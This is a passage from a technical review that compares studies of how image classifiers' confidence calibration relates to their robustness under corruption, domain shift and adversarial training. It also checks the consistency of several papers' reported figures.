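| Motion blur, severity 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

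Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as severity rose. Under the strongest noise, the 16 models had an average ECE of about 0.67 and an average accuracy of 8%. If nearly all of that calibration error is overconfidence, their average confidence was about 75%. Low accuracy is understandable at severity 5, where full cloud cover may hide whatever the label refers to, but a classifier's confidence should also be low when nothing in the image is recognisable.

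The models' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking by ECE under cloud perturbation of severity 3. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Accuracy rankings held up better than calibration rankings under cloud, but their τ was still just 0.39, so only about 70% of pairs kept their order. Under sensor noise, accuracy rankings held up no better than calibration rankings had under cloud, with a τ of 0.05 at severity 3 and −0.13 at severity 5. Each of these figures is imprecise because there were only 16 models. These results don't show that accuracy rankings generally survive a shift and calibration rankings don't.

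The ECE rankings under cloud were similar at severities 3 and 5 (τ = 0.72). A developer who expects cloud can therefore learn a good deal from testing at one severity, but the result may not apply to other perturbations. Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, had the lowest ECE of all the models under cloud of severity 3, at 0.09. Its ECE was also 0.09 under motion blur of the same severity, but a larger transformer scored 0.04.

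Swin-Tiny may have been underconfident on clean images, which would partly explain its low ECE under cloud. Its ECE on clean images was 0.064, the highest of the 16 models. If it was underconfident there, losing accuracy under cloud would have brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. Temperature scaling on clean images raised its ECE under cloud of severity 3 by 0.069. This fits the explanation, because correcting underconfidence on clean images would also raise the model's confidence under cloud, where its accuracy was lower.

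The geospatial models matched the others on clean images but had a higher ECE in every combination of perturbation and severity. They were also slightly less accurate on shifted images, so their specialised training brought no visible gain in robustness. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the embeddings explain this. They measured how well the embeddings kept their arrangement when the images were corrupted, on a scale where 1 means no change. The geospatial models averaged about 0.82 and the others about 0.61.

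A stable embedding did not indicate robustness here. The classifier received nearly the same input as before and so gave nearly the same confidence, even though the information needed for the right answer was gone. About 14% of the geospatial models' predictions, and 6% of the other models', were wrong, had confidence above 90%, and were for images whose embeddings had moved more than usual.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. The two groups also differ in design, size and training recipe, and one geospatial model, Panopticon, had stable embeddings and the fewest of these confident errors. The models pretrained on everyday photographs may also have had an advantage because their training often includes blurred and recoloured images.

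### Systems that act on confidence

Lehmann and colleagues also simulated a system that hands its least certain images to a person. They rejected the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measured how much more accurate the rest were than the full set. As the perturbations became more severe, this improvement shrank towards zero. For a few models, the remaining predictions were slightly less accurate than the full set.

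Confidence sometimes falls far enough that a system gives no answer. For each image, the system in *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) returns only the classes that pass a threshold chosen on clean images. On ImageNet-C, the share of images for which no class passed ranged from 6.3% for brightness at severity 3 to 75.7% for contrast at severity 5.

Withholding most answers is sensible when images have almost no contrast, but the answers the system did give were usually wrong. At severity 5, it returned at least one class for 24.3% of images, and the set contained the correct class for 5.3% of all images, so the non-empty sets were right about 22% of the time. The corresponding figure for brightness at severity 3 is about 90%.

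In a model cascade, a cheap model takes the place of the first reader and an expensive one takes the place of the expert. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, built one from a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. The small network classifies every image first. If its confidence is at least 0.7, the cascade accepts the answer, and otherwise it defers the image to the ResNet-18. If $d$ is the share of images deferred, $a_S$ the small network's accuracy on the images it keeps and $a_L$ the large network's accuracy on the rest, the cascade's accuracy is

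$$a = (1-d)\,a_S + d\,a_L$$

Perturbation can lower both accuracies and change $d$ and which images the cascade defers. If the small network becomes overconfident, it keeps images it should have passed on, and if it becomes underconfident, it wastes energy by passing on images it could have classified.

Mitra and colleagues trained the small network further to make its confidence suitable for this role. The training rewarded high confidence on images the network classified correctly and pushed it to give the classes more equal probabilities on images it got wrong. The training used only clean images, and the threshold stayed at 0.7 throughout.

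On clean CIFAR-10 images, the cascade's accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 94.1% for the large network alone and 75.2% for the small one, and it used about 60% of the large network's energy. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 77.1% for the large network, and it reportedly produced a tenth of the emissions. That saving is hard to believe, because the cascade deferred 78.7% of the images, so it still had to run the large network on most of them.

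Noise disrupted the choice of which CIFAR-10 images to defer. Mitra and colleagues score this choice on a scale where 0 is no better than deferring at random and 1 is ideal, and the score fell from 0.686 on clean images to about 0.35. The large network would have been worth consulting, since under the mildest noise it was right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%. (The paper calls this a gap of 27 points, but it is 17.)

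The size of the resulting loss is uncertain because the reported accuracies are hard to reconcile. The cascade scored between 38% and 58% under noise, depending on severity, while the small network alone scored 67% under mild noise. The cascade could score lower than the small network only if the large network did worse than the small one on the deferred images. The figures may come from different versions of the small network.

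On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks in the cascade to about 10% accuracy or less, so better deferral could not have made the cascade accurate.

Confidence failed most clearly on short sequences of gradually changing images. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the type of perturbation. Although the images were harder, the small network's confidence reached 0.7 more often, so the share of images it deferred fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74.4% to between 51% and 59%, and the share deferred fell from 78.7% to about 60%.

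In these tests, confident answers became more common as accuracy dropped. The cascade therefore deferred less often and used less energy, which an operator watching the deferral rate for signs of trouble could have mistaken for an improvement. Mitra and colleagues also report that the cascade's answers changed less often from frame to frame, and warn against reading this as robustness. The size of the decrease is hard to interpret, because a sequence of identical clean frames would produce no changes.

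## Are the more robust models also the better calibrated ones?

The more accuracy a model keeps on shifted images, the less its confidence can exceed that accuracy. It can still be worse calibrated than a model that loses far more accuracy, so whether robustness and calibration go together has to be tested on real models.

### What robustness implies about confidence

Under a shift, the signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) grows by the accuracy lost minus the confidence lost. If average confidence does not rise, the growth can't exceed the accuracy lost:

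$$\text{gap}_{\text{shifted}} - \text{gap}_{\text{clean}} \le \text{accuracy lost}$$

If a model loses 5 points of accuracy and its average confidence does not rise, its average overconfidence grows by at most 5 points. It can grow by more if confidence rises while accuracy falls, as apparently happened with the small network in the model cascade.

This limit does not ensure good calibration, as two invented models show:

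| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean confidence | Shifted accuracy | Shifted confidence | Clean gap | Shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 82% | 70% | 81% | 2 points | 11 points |
| B | 76% | 76% | 50% | 52% | 0 points | 2 points |

Model A is more robust than model B, since it loses 10 points of accuracy on the shifted images and B loses 26, but A is worse calibrated on those images. On 1,000 of them, A makes 300 errors when its confidence implies 190, while B makes 500 when its confidence implies 480.

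The models differ in how much of the lost accuracy shows up as lost confidence. If $r$ is the confidence lost divided by the accuracy lost, then

$$\text{growth of the gap} = (1-r)\times\text{accuracy lost}$$

For A, $r$ is 1/10, and for B it is 24/26, or about 0.92. If every model had the same $r$ below 1, the models that lost less accuracy would always gain less overconfidence. This link weakens as $r$ varies more between models, and differences in the clean gap weaken it further.

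The limit also applies only to averages, and expected calibration error (ECE) can grow even if a model loses no accuracy. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on clean images, with half its answers at 90% confidence and half at 70%. If a shift lowers accuracy to 70% in the first half and raises it to 90% in the second, while confidence stays the same, overall accuracy is still 80% and the signed gap is still zero, but the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.20. An exact swap like this is unlikely, but any shift that changes which images are difficult can have a similar, milder effect.

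### Accuracy and calibration on shifted photographs

The main evidence for a link between robustness and calibration comes from Minderer and colleagues, who compared seven families of classifiers in 2021. They tested them on ImageNet-C and on three sets of undamaged images, which were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them). ECE generally rose with the severity of the corruption in every family, but more slowly for vision transformers and for MLP-Mixer, a design with neither convolutions nor attention. These two families were also among the most accurate on shifted images.

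Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean photographs but usually better calibrated under strong corruption, especially after temperature scaling. On the shifted datasets without added corruption, Minderer and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration.

Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. But the differences between families remained much the same when each model's Brier score and negative log-likelihood were compared with what its error rate would predict, so accuracy alone doesn't explain those differences.

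In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) tested 13 models on the same three undamaged sets and on ImageNet-Sketch. The models included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design and training choices from transformers and appeared after the 2021 comparison. BiT is an older family of enlarged ResNets, and Swin is a transformer that works on small windows of the image. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

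| Model | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.2 / 9.4 | 67.1 / 15.8 | 47.6 / 15.3 | 30.8 / 29.9 | 35.1 / 31.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0 / 1.4 | 66.3 / 4.7 | 43.2 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 22.9 | 18.2 / 13.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4 / 1.8 | 74.3 / 5.3 | 61.5 / 3.1 | 47.1 / 12.0 | 46.0 / 10.7 |
| Swin-L | 85.8 / 5.5 | 76.7 / 3.0 | 64.2 / 2.1 | 59.5 / 6.2 | 48.9 / 8.7 |
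| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5 / 2.9 | 75.4 / 2.9 | 62.5 / 2.6 | 52.6 / 8.3 | 48.6 / 8.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.6 / 2.4 | 77.2 / 4.0 | 66.0 / 2.9 | 61.1 / 7.5 | 52.7 / 11.2 |

BiT-R152x4 and ViT-B/16, in the first two rows, are a real example of models A and B. They are equally accurate on clean photographs. On sketches, BiT is right almost twice as often, but its ECE is more than twice as high.

Across all 13 models, the more accurate ones still tend to be better calibrated. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the published figures, where 1 means the more accurate model always has the lower ECE. The last column covers only the six models that were most accurate on every shifted set: the three ConvNeXts, the two Swins and ViT-L/16.

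| Shifted set | All 13 models | Six most accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.70 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Sketches | 0.58 | −0.60 |

Much of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the newer models and the six BiT models, which were inaccurate and badly calibrated on every shifted set. Among the six best models, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated only on ImageNet-A, and on sketches they tended to be worse calibrated, though six models are too few for a precise estimate. ConvNeXt-XL was the most accurate model on all four sets but never had the lowest ECE. Replacing an old BiT model with any of these six would improve both accuracy and calibration, but choosing among the six by accuracy wouldn't reliably find the best calibrated one.

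The results also weaken Minderer and colleagues' tentative explanation that avoiding convolutions improves calibration. ConvNeXt is convolutional, yet it is about as well calibrated on shifted images as the best transformers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that neither type of architecture was clearly better.

### Models that start out underconfident

The newer models may also look better calibrated on shifted images because of how confident they are on clean ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older classifiers (a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. The paper measured the calibration of all six models on clean photographs, on 95 corrupted versions of them, on ImageNetV2 and on ImageNet-A.

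On clean photographs, the newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, and the older vision transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. As corruption became more severe, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' fell. On ImageNetV2, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older models and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer ones. The newer models' initial underconfidence offset some of the overconfidence the shift added.

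Hekler and colleagues found that initial underconfidence explained only part of the difference. The gap between confidence and accuracy also grew less in the newer models than in the older ones. After recalibration on clean images, which removes most of the initial underconfidence, the newer models still had lower ECE on shifted images. These results support a link between robustness and calibration, but they can't establish its cause because the six models differ in design, training and pretraining data.

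Recalibration could also increase calibration error. For EVA, temperature scaling on clean images raised the ECE by 0.018 at corruption severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, because it removed underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the corruption. ConvNeXt, by contrast, remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

The pattern did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet, a vision transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and applied 15 types of corruption, including some specific to this field, such as black corners. The ECE of all four models rose along with their error rate. BEiT's accuracy and ECE worsened the least, but ConvNeXt had higher accuracy and lower ECE on the corrupted images. Which of the two was more robust depends on whether robustness means losing little accuracy or having high accuracy on corrupted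 images.

Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer models' behaviour on ImageNet to training on large amounts of similar images rather than to architecture. This can't be the whole explanation, because their older vision transformer was also pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. Details of training probably matter too. Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% for ConvNeXt-B on clean images, while Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4% for a model with the same name and the same two stages of training data. The accuracies were 85.5% and 86.2%, so the two groups probably tested different trained versions.

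### When calibration is measured on clean images

The largest comparison found little connection between robustness and calibration, but it measured calibration on clean photographs only. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?*, scored 326 published classifiers on nine qualities. (The satellite-image study by Lehmann and colleagues has a title that begins the same way.) The nine include three kinds of robustness, each calculated as accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy:

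- Corruption robustness uses ImageNet-C.
- Adversarial robustness uses two standard attacks.
- Domain robustness uses drawings, sketches, silhouettes, edge images and photographs repainted in other styles.

Calibration error had no significant rank correlation with corruption robustness or adversarial robustness across the 326 models. It was significantly correlated with domain robustness, with reliance on shape rather than texture, and with how evenly accuracy and confidence were spread over the classes. The paper is inconsistent about whether calibration error was also correlated with accuracy. One passage limits the significant correlations to those three qualities, while another reports that more accurate models had significantly lower calibration error.

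These correlations can't show whether robust models are better calibrated on shifted images. They would be good indirect evidence if calibration on clean images predicted calibration on shifted ones, but studies have found different results. Minderer and colleagues found that the model families with the best clean calibration were also the best calibrated on several shifted sets. Among the satellite-image models, the ranking by clean calibration was almost unrelated to the ranking by calibration on shifted images.

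Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of similar models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the average for the group named first, and a lower calibration error is better.

| Comparison | Models per group | Corruption robustness | Domain robustness | Clean calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: standard ImageNet → larger ImageNet | 14 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
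| Transformers: standard ImageNet → larger ImageNet | 16 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Labelled training → self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Convolutional networks → transformers | 46 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.62 | 0.0048 → 0.0046 |
| Standard models → vision-language models | 24 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

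More training data improved both robustness and calibration. Self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabeled images, improved robustness, while calibration error rose slightly but not significantly. A change in training can therefore make a model more robust without making its confidence on clean images more accurate.

Another comparison points strongly against a link, but its figures look doubtful. A training recipe with 600 passes through the data lowered the calibration error of 19 models from 0.0044 to 0.0030, while their corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06. With a clean accuracy of 80%, a score of 0.06 means about 5% accuracy on corrupted images. The ordinary ResNet-50 of 2019 reached about 39%, so a problem in the evaluation seems more likely than a real drop this large.

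Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and found that more data raised accuracy but had an inconsistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively on clean photographs. Hesse and colleagues did find an improvement in calibration with more data, but they scored models without recalibrating them. The improvement may therefore lie mainly in the scale of the logits, which a single fitted temperature can correct.

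The figures from Pinto and colleagues can also be used to check whether a model's clean ECE predicts how much accuracy it will lose. Across their 13 models, the rank correlation between clean ECE and lost accuracy is only 0.12 on ImageNetV2 and 0.17 on sketches. ViT-B/16 had the lowest clean ECE and lost the most accuracy on sketches, about 60 points. Without that model, the correlations rise to 0.39 and 0.49, so these data don't rule out a moderate relation. But they do show that a model can have low ECE on clean images without being robust.

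### CLIP and its successors

In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, vision-language models such as CLIP show the sharpest contrast between robustness and calibration. Their domain robustness averaged 1.00, meaning that on average they were as accurate on drawings and silhouettes as on ordinary photographs. But their calibration error was nearly eight times that of comparable standard models.

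This seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found the original CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Training data may explain part of the difference. According to Hesse and colleagues, a 2023 study by Tu, Deng and Gedeon found that CLIP models trained on other collections of images and text could be worse calibrated. In Hesse and colleagues' own results, OpenAI's large CLIP model had a calibration error of 0.0110, about a third of the average for the vision-language models in the matched comparison.

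The way these models classify images may also contribute to their poor calibration. The ImageNet classifiers they were compared with learned the scale of their logits from the ImageNet labels. CLIP compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of the class names without training on those labels, so the scale of its logits comes from pretraining and may not suit the new task. If so, temperature scaling could remove much of the difference in calibration, and the combination of high domain robustness and poor calibration would not be fundamental to these models.

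In the same comparison, vision-language models were much more robust than standard models to domain shifts, such as drawings, but slightly less robust to corruptions, such as fog or blur. Robustness to one kind of shift need not extend to another, so whether the more robust models are also better calibrated may depend on the kind of shift.

### Street scenes in bad weather

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) also found better robustness without better calibration, this time on shifted images. It tested models that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, which contains daytime pictures of European cities in mostly good weather. One shifted set came from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, and the other showed streets in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

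The standard score for this task is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average over all classes of a per-class ratio. The ratio is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The error is 100% minus this score.

The error of the newer models roughly doubled from Cityscapes to the bad-weather pictures, while that of older ResNet models roughly tripled. The ECE of both groups rose by a factor of about 40, partly because it started so low, under about 2%. The ECE in bad weather was still serious, at roughly 16% to 22%.

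Temperature scaling on Cityscapes made little difference to ECE in bad weather. After scaling, there was a mild positive link between robustness and calibration among the transformers. The better calibrated ResNet models were generally less robust. ConvNeXt was among the most robust models but worse calibrated than others with similar mIoU.

de Jorge and colleagues conclude that the link seen in image classification does not extend to segmentation. The scores may account for part of the contrast. Mean intersection over union gives every class the same weight, while ECE gives every pixel the same weight. A model that becomes much better at finding pedestrians and traffic signs could raise its mIoU considerably while hardly changing its accuracy over all pixels, because road, sky and buildings fill most of a typical street picture. Its ECE would then have little reason to fall. Even so, an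 operator who reads the pixel probabilities as chances of being right would be badly misled by both the old and the new models.

### Robustness and error detection

Newer and more robust models seem better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones when the images shift. Pinto et al. and de Jorge et al. both measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which compares rejecting the least confident answers with ideal and random rejection. The ratio is 100% if a model rejects all its errors first, 0 if it does no better than random, and negative if it does worse.

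In the classification study, every newer model detected its errors better than every BiT model on ImageNetV2 and on sketches. On sketches, the BiT models scored between 59% and 60% on error detection and the newer models between 64% and 70%. ViT-B/16 scored 64% although it classified only 18% of the images correctly. In the street scenes, the older ResNet models detected their errors better on Cityscapes, but the newer models did better in bad weather. For shifted images, the evidence links robustness more consistently to error detection than to calibration, but it comes from comparing generations of models that differ in many ways.

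The results for ImageNet-R are harder to believe. All but one of the 13 classifiers had a negative ratio there, including ViT-L/16, which had a ratio of −34% but an ECE of only 3% on the same images. Pinto and colleagues take this as a warning that a model with low ECE can be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. That is possible only if nearly all the model's confidences lie close together, because otherwise a low ECE means that answers with higher confidence are right more often.

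ImageNet-R contains only 200 of the 1,000 classes. The calculations of the two scores may have treated the other 800 differently, which could explain the conflict. The ratios on ImageNet-A, which also has 200 classes, are also erratic, ranging from −11% to 92%. On the two sets with all 1,000 classes, every model's ratio was between 59% and 72%.

Minderer and colleagues asked which of two models a developer should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They compared a large BiT model with a small one whose error rate was 8 points higher but whose ECE was 0.009 lower. A system using either model could reject uncertain images for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower total penalty at every value they tried, as long as the system rejected no more than 70% of the images. At a fixed rejection rate, however, the total penalty depends on accuracy and on the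 order of the confidences, so this result doesn't show that calibration is unimportant.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they compared and in where they measured calibration:

| Study | Models | Robustness to | Calibration measured on | Recalibrated? | Link with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minderer and colleagues | Seven families of classifiers | Corruption and undamaged shifted images | Clean and shifted images | With and without | Yes |
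| Pinto and colleagues | 13 classifiers | Undamaged shifted images | Clean and shifted images | No | Mainly between older and newer models |
| Hekler and colleagues | Six classifiers | Corruption and undamaged shifted images | Clean and shifted images | With and without | Yes on ImageNet, mixed on skin lesions |
| Hesse and colleagues | 326 classifiers | Corruption, new domains and attacks | Clean images only | No | Only for new domains |
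| de Jorge and colleagues | Segmentation models | Other cities and bad weather | Clean and shifted images | With and without | No overall link |

Clean accuracy affects several of these results, because a model that is more accurate everywhere can look both robust and well calibrated on shifted images even if the shift reduces its accuracy as much as any other model's. Hesse and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing by clean accuracy, which may be one reason they found a weaker link between robustness and calibration. None of the five main comparisons uses effective robustness, which measures whether a model does better on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts.

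The answer can also depend on how the calibration score is computed. When Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models on 40,000 clean photographs after temperature scaling, the more accurate models had higher ECE with 15 bins of about 2,700 images each, but lower ECE with 5,000 bins of eight images each. Small bins bias ECE upward, and this bias is stronger for less accurate models.

Hesse and colleagues use a different score, the geometric mean of ECE and adaptive calibration error. ECE covers only the model's top answer, while the adaptive error averages the gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency over every class. With 1,000 classes, most probabilities and frequencies are close to zero, so the adaptive error is usually tiny. For example, an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0003 give a combined score of about 0.0035. A model can improve its combined score through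 small changes in probabilities that no user would look at, even as the confidence in its top answer becomes less accurate.

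## Does training for robustness improve calibration?

Published models differ in design, data and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of robustness on calibration. Experiments that keep the network the same and change only its training come closer. The two main methods of training for robustness are data augmentation, which alters the training images in ways chosen in advance, and adversarial training, which alters them to increase the model's error.

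### Mixing images: AugMix, mixup and PixMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, sends each training image $x$ through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours. The software averages the three results with random weights $w_i$, then averages that blend with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

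Here $c_i$ is a chain and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The recipe leaves out operations that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as blur and contrast changes.

The network sees the original and two different mixes, $x'$ and $x''$, and the training loss includes a penalty for disagreement among its three predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_y(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(x),\,p(x'),\,p(x'')\big)$$

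The first term rewards probability on the correct class $y$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If the network gives "cat" 90% on the original and 60% on each mix, with the rest on "dog", the divergence is about 0.05. If it gives "cat" 70% on all three, the divergence is zero. The divergence is also zero if all three predictions give "dog" 99%, because the penalty does not depend on the label.

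The penalty could help or harm calibration. It discourages high confidence on the original image if the network can't maintain that confidence on the altered copies. But it also discourages drops in confidence when an image changes, and confidence should drop if the change makes errors more likely.

Mixup, an older method by Zhang and colleagues, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The loss on that image is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts those probabilities, and rises to 0.93 if it gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Mixup therefore penalises extreme confidence directly, much as label smoothing does. Thulasidasan and colleagues found in 2019 that mixup improved calibration, and that blending the images without the labels did not bring the same benefit.

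PixMix, introduced by Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues in 2021, repeatedly mixes a training image with structurally complex pictures such as fractals by adding or multiplying pixel values. A cat image keeps the label "cat" however much fractal is mixed in, and the training loss does not penalize the model for making different predictions on different versions of the same image. Any improvement in calibration must therefore come from the variety of the images, because the labels do not encourage lower confidence.

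The original AugMix and PixMix papers both reported lower calibration error on corrupted images than with ordinary training. They used a root-mean-square version of the error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so their figures aren't comparable with ordinary expected calibration error (ECE). Both methods also made the networks more accurate on corrupted images, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Lower calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that confidence tracked a loss of accuracy any better.

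### Newer results on accuracy

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retested AugMix and mixup alongside its own new method, which modifies the network's first layer. Early in training, the method compares each filter's output on clean images with its output on altered copies. It keeps the half whose output changes least and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of the ones it kept.

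The table gives clean accuracy in percent and mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. The last column uses corruptions that account for the three-dimensional layout of the scene.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ten other corruptions | mCE, 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
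| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| New method | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| New method with AugMix | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| New method with mixup | 74.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 | 68.8 |
| Modern training recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| New method with modern recipe | 79.5 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 60.9 |

Mixup did at least as well as AugMix on every set, although AugMix was designed for corruptions. The new method lowered the error on ImageNet-C in each case but reduced clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points. It did slightly worse on the ten other corruptions when combined with AugMix.

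Its benefit was also smaller in real weather. Across six segmentation models trained to label street scenes, it raised the standard score by about 4 points on average under synthetic corruptions. On real pictures of fog, night, rain and snow, the average gain was about 0.9 points, and most of that came from one model.

These comparisons measure accuracy, not calibration. Yang and colleagues show that their method makes a network's internal features change less when an image is corrupted, but the satellite-image comparison by Lehmann and colleagues showed that stable features do not guarantee reliable confidence.

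### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Adversarial training solves two problems, one inside the other. In the notation of Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f^{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

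For each training image $x$, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$, within a size limit $\epsilon$, that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ the most. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on these altered images. Because the best $\delta$ depends on the current weights, the inner step repeats its search at every training step.

A simplified case shows what this does to confidence. Suppose there are two classes, the network gives every altered image the same confidence $p$, and it classifies 60% of them correctly. Its average loss is

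$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

If a two-class network is right 60% of the time, its average cross-entropy loss is lowest at a confidence of $p = 0.6$, where it equals 0.67. At 99% confidence the loss would be 1.85, because each of the 40% of wrong answers would add a large penalty. Ordinary training also penalises confident errors, but large networks soon make almost none on clean training images, so raising the confidence keeps lowering the loss. Adversarial training keeps supplying images that the network gets wrong, so it continues to penalise overconfidence.

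The loss therefore favours confidence that matches accuracy *on the altered images*. Clean images are easier, and if the same network classifies 87% of them correctly with an average confidence of 70%, it is underconfident on them by 17 points. The objective does not correct this.

Ledda and colleagues also argue this on theoretical grounds. In their account, ordinary training brings the predicted probabilities closer to the true ones, while adversarial training makes them less certain than the true ones. If so, lower confidence on clean images is itself a calibration error, though it may offset some of the overconfidence that a later shift adds.

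### 71 pairs of models

Grabinski and colleagues ran the broadest test of adversarial training and confidence in 2022. They compared each of 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with a conventionally trained network of the same architecture. Of the adversarially trained models, 49 classify CIFAR-10, 17 CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet.

The tests included two attacks, PGD and Squares. PGD uses the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss, and resembles the attacks used in training. Squares works without access to the network's internals. It changes the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, so the models had probably not seen this kind of attack in training.

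On clean CIFAR-10 images, the paper reports a mean ECE of 0.67 for the conventional models and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The first figure can't be ordinary ECE, because a model that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE larger than its error rate. The conventional models averaged 92.2% accuracy on clean images, calculated from the paper's list, so their mean ECE could be at most about 0.08. A strongly underconfident model could exceed this limit, but Grabinski and colleagues describe the conventional models as highly confident.

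The paper's definition offers a possible explanation:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_p = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy at that confidence}|^p\,\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary score. Larger exponents give more weight to the largest gaps, until the score approaches the largest gap at any level of confidence. The paper doesn't state which exponent it used. An exponent of 2 raises the upper limit only to $\sqrt{0.078}$, or about 0.28, and reaching 0.67 would take an exponent above 6. The figure may therefore reflect a large gap that affects few images, and in any case it doesn't show that conventional models overstate their accuracy by 67 points.

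The corresponding figures for CIFAR-100 don't show a consistent advantage.

| Images | Conventional models | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.308 | 0.296 |
| PGD attack | 0.216 | 0.231 |
| Squares attack | 0.278 | 0.208 |

The difference on clean images is tiny compared with the variation between models, and the conventional models have the lower score under PGD, although Grabinski and colleagues claim in the paper's caption that adversarial training has an advantage in all three cases. They also warn that the PGD figures are not meaningful, because the conventional models are almost always wrong under that attack.

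The paired models also differ in more than adversarial training. The conventional models used no external data, even when their counterparts did. In one pair, the adversarially trained network classified 92.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.9% for the conventional one, even though adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Differences in data or other aspects of training could account for some of the differences in confidence.

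### Less confident, but better calibrated?

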